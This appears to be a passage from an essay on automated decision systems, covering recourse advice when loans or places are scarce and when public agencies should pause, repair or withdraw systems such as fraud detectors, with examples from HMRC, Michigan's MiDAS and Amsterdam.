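Khotanlou and colleagues give each match between an applicant and a lender a value that falls as the effort the applicant needs to qualify rises. They then choose the matches with the highest total value without exceeding any lender's capacity. They call the difference between this total and the total if every applicant could have their best option the "welfare gap". Moving capacity to the lenders whose requirements applicants can meet with the least effort reduces the gap. But if there are fewer loans than applicants, some people will get nothing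 however good the advice is.

Their method assumes a central planner who can direct applicants and perhaps move capacity between lenders. Competing banks have no such planner, but a city allocating places on training courses might. Khotanlou and colleagues also cite simulations by Fonseca and co-authors in which advice became less effective as new applicants arrived.

An honest adviser should say how many places are left and how long the advice is likely to remain valid. If nothing an applicant can do would make a place likely, telling her so is kinder than setting her a task. Helping everyone would require more money or more places.

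### When to repair and when to withdraw

Repairing a system makes most sense when someone can identify the fault, correct it and show on new cases that the correction worked. HMRC's revised child benefit checks come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

An agency can pause a system while repairing it. Suppose that each month a fraud detector wrongly stops 500 benefits and prevents £200,000 in overpayments. If the repair takes three months, running the detector during that time would wrongly stop 1,500 more benefits and save £600,000. The agency should pause it if each wrongful stop does more than £400 of harm. When a mistake can lead to jail or eviction, the agency should pause the system even before it knows the exact error rate, because restarting software is easier than undoing either harm.

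Withdrawing a system is better than repairing it when the facts needed for a decision don't exist, or when people object to the system's aim and not just its performance. Withdrawal is also reasonable when repeated repairs haven't made the system better than a simpler alternative. Under Wang and colleagues' presumption against predictive systems, developers would have to show that the repaired system is better.

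Turning off a system doesn't undo its past decisions. Michigan, for example, kept collecting money from some people after it stopped MiDAS's automatic fraud findings. An agency that withdraws a system should reopen the decisions the system influenced, starting with those that are still costing people money.

It also needs to check what replaces the system. When Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, it promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed publication several times.
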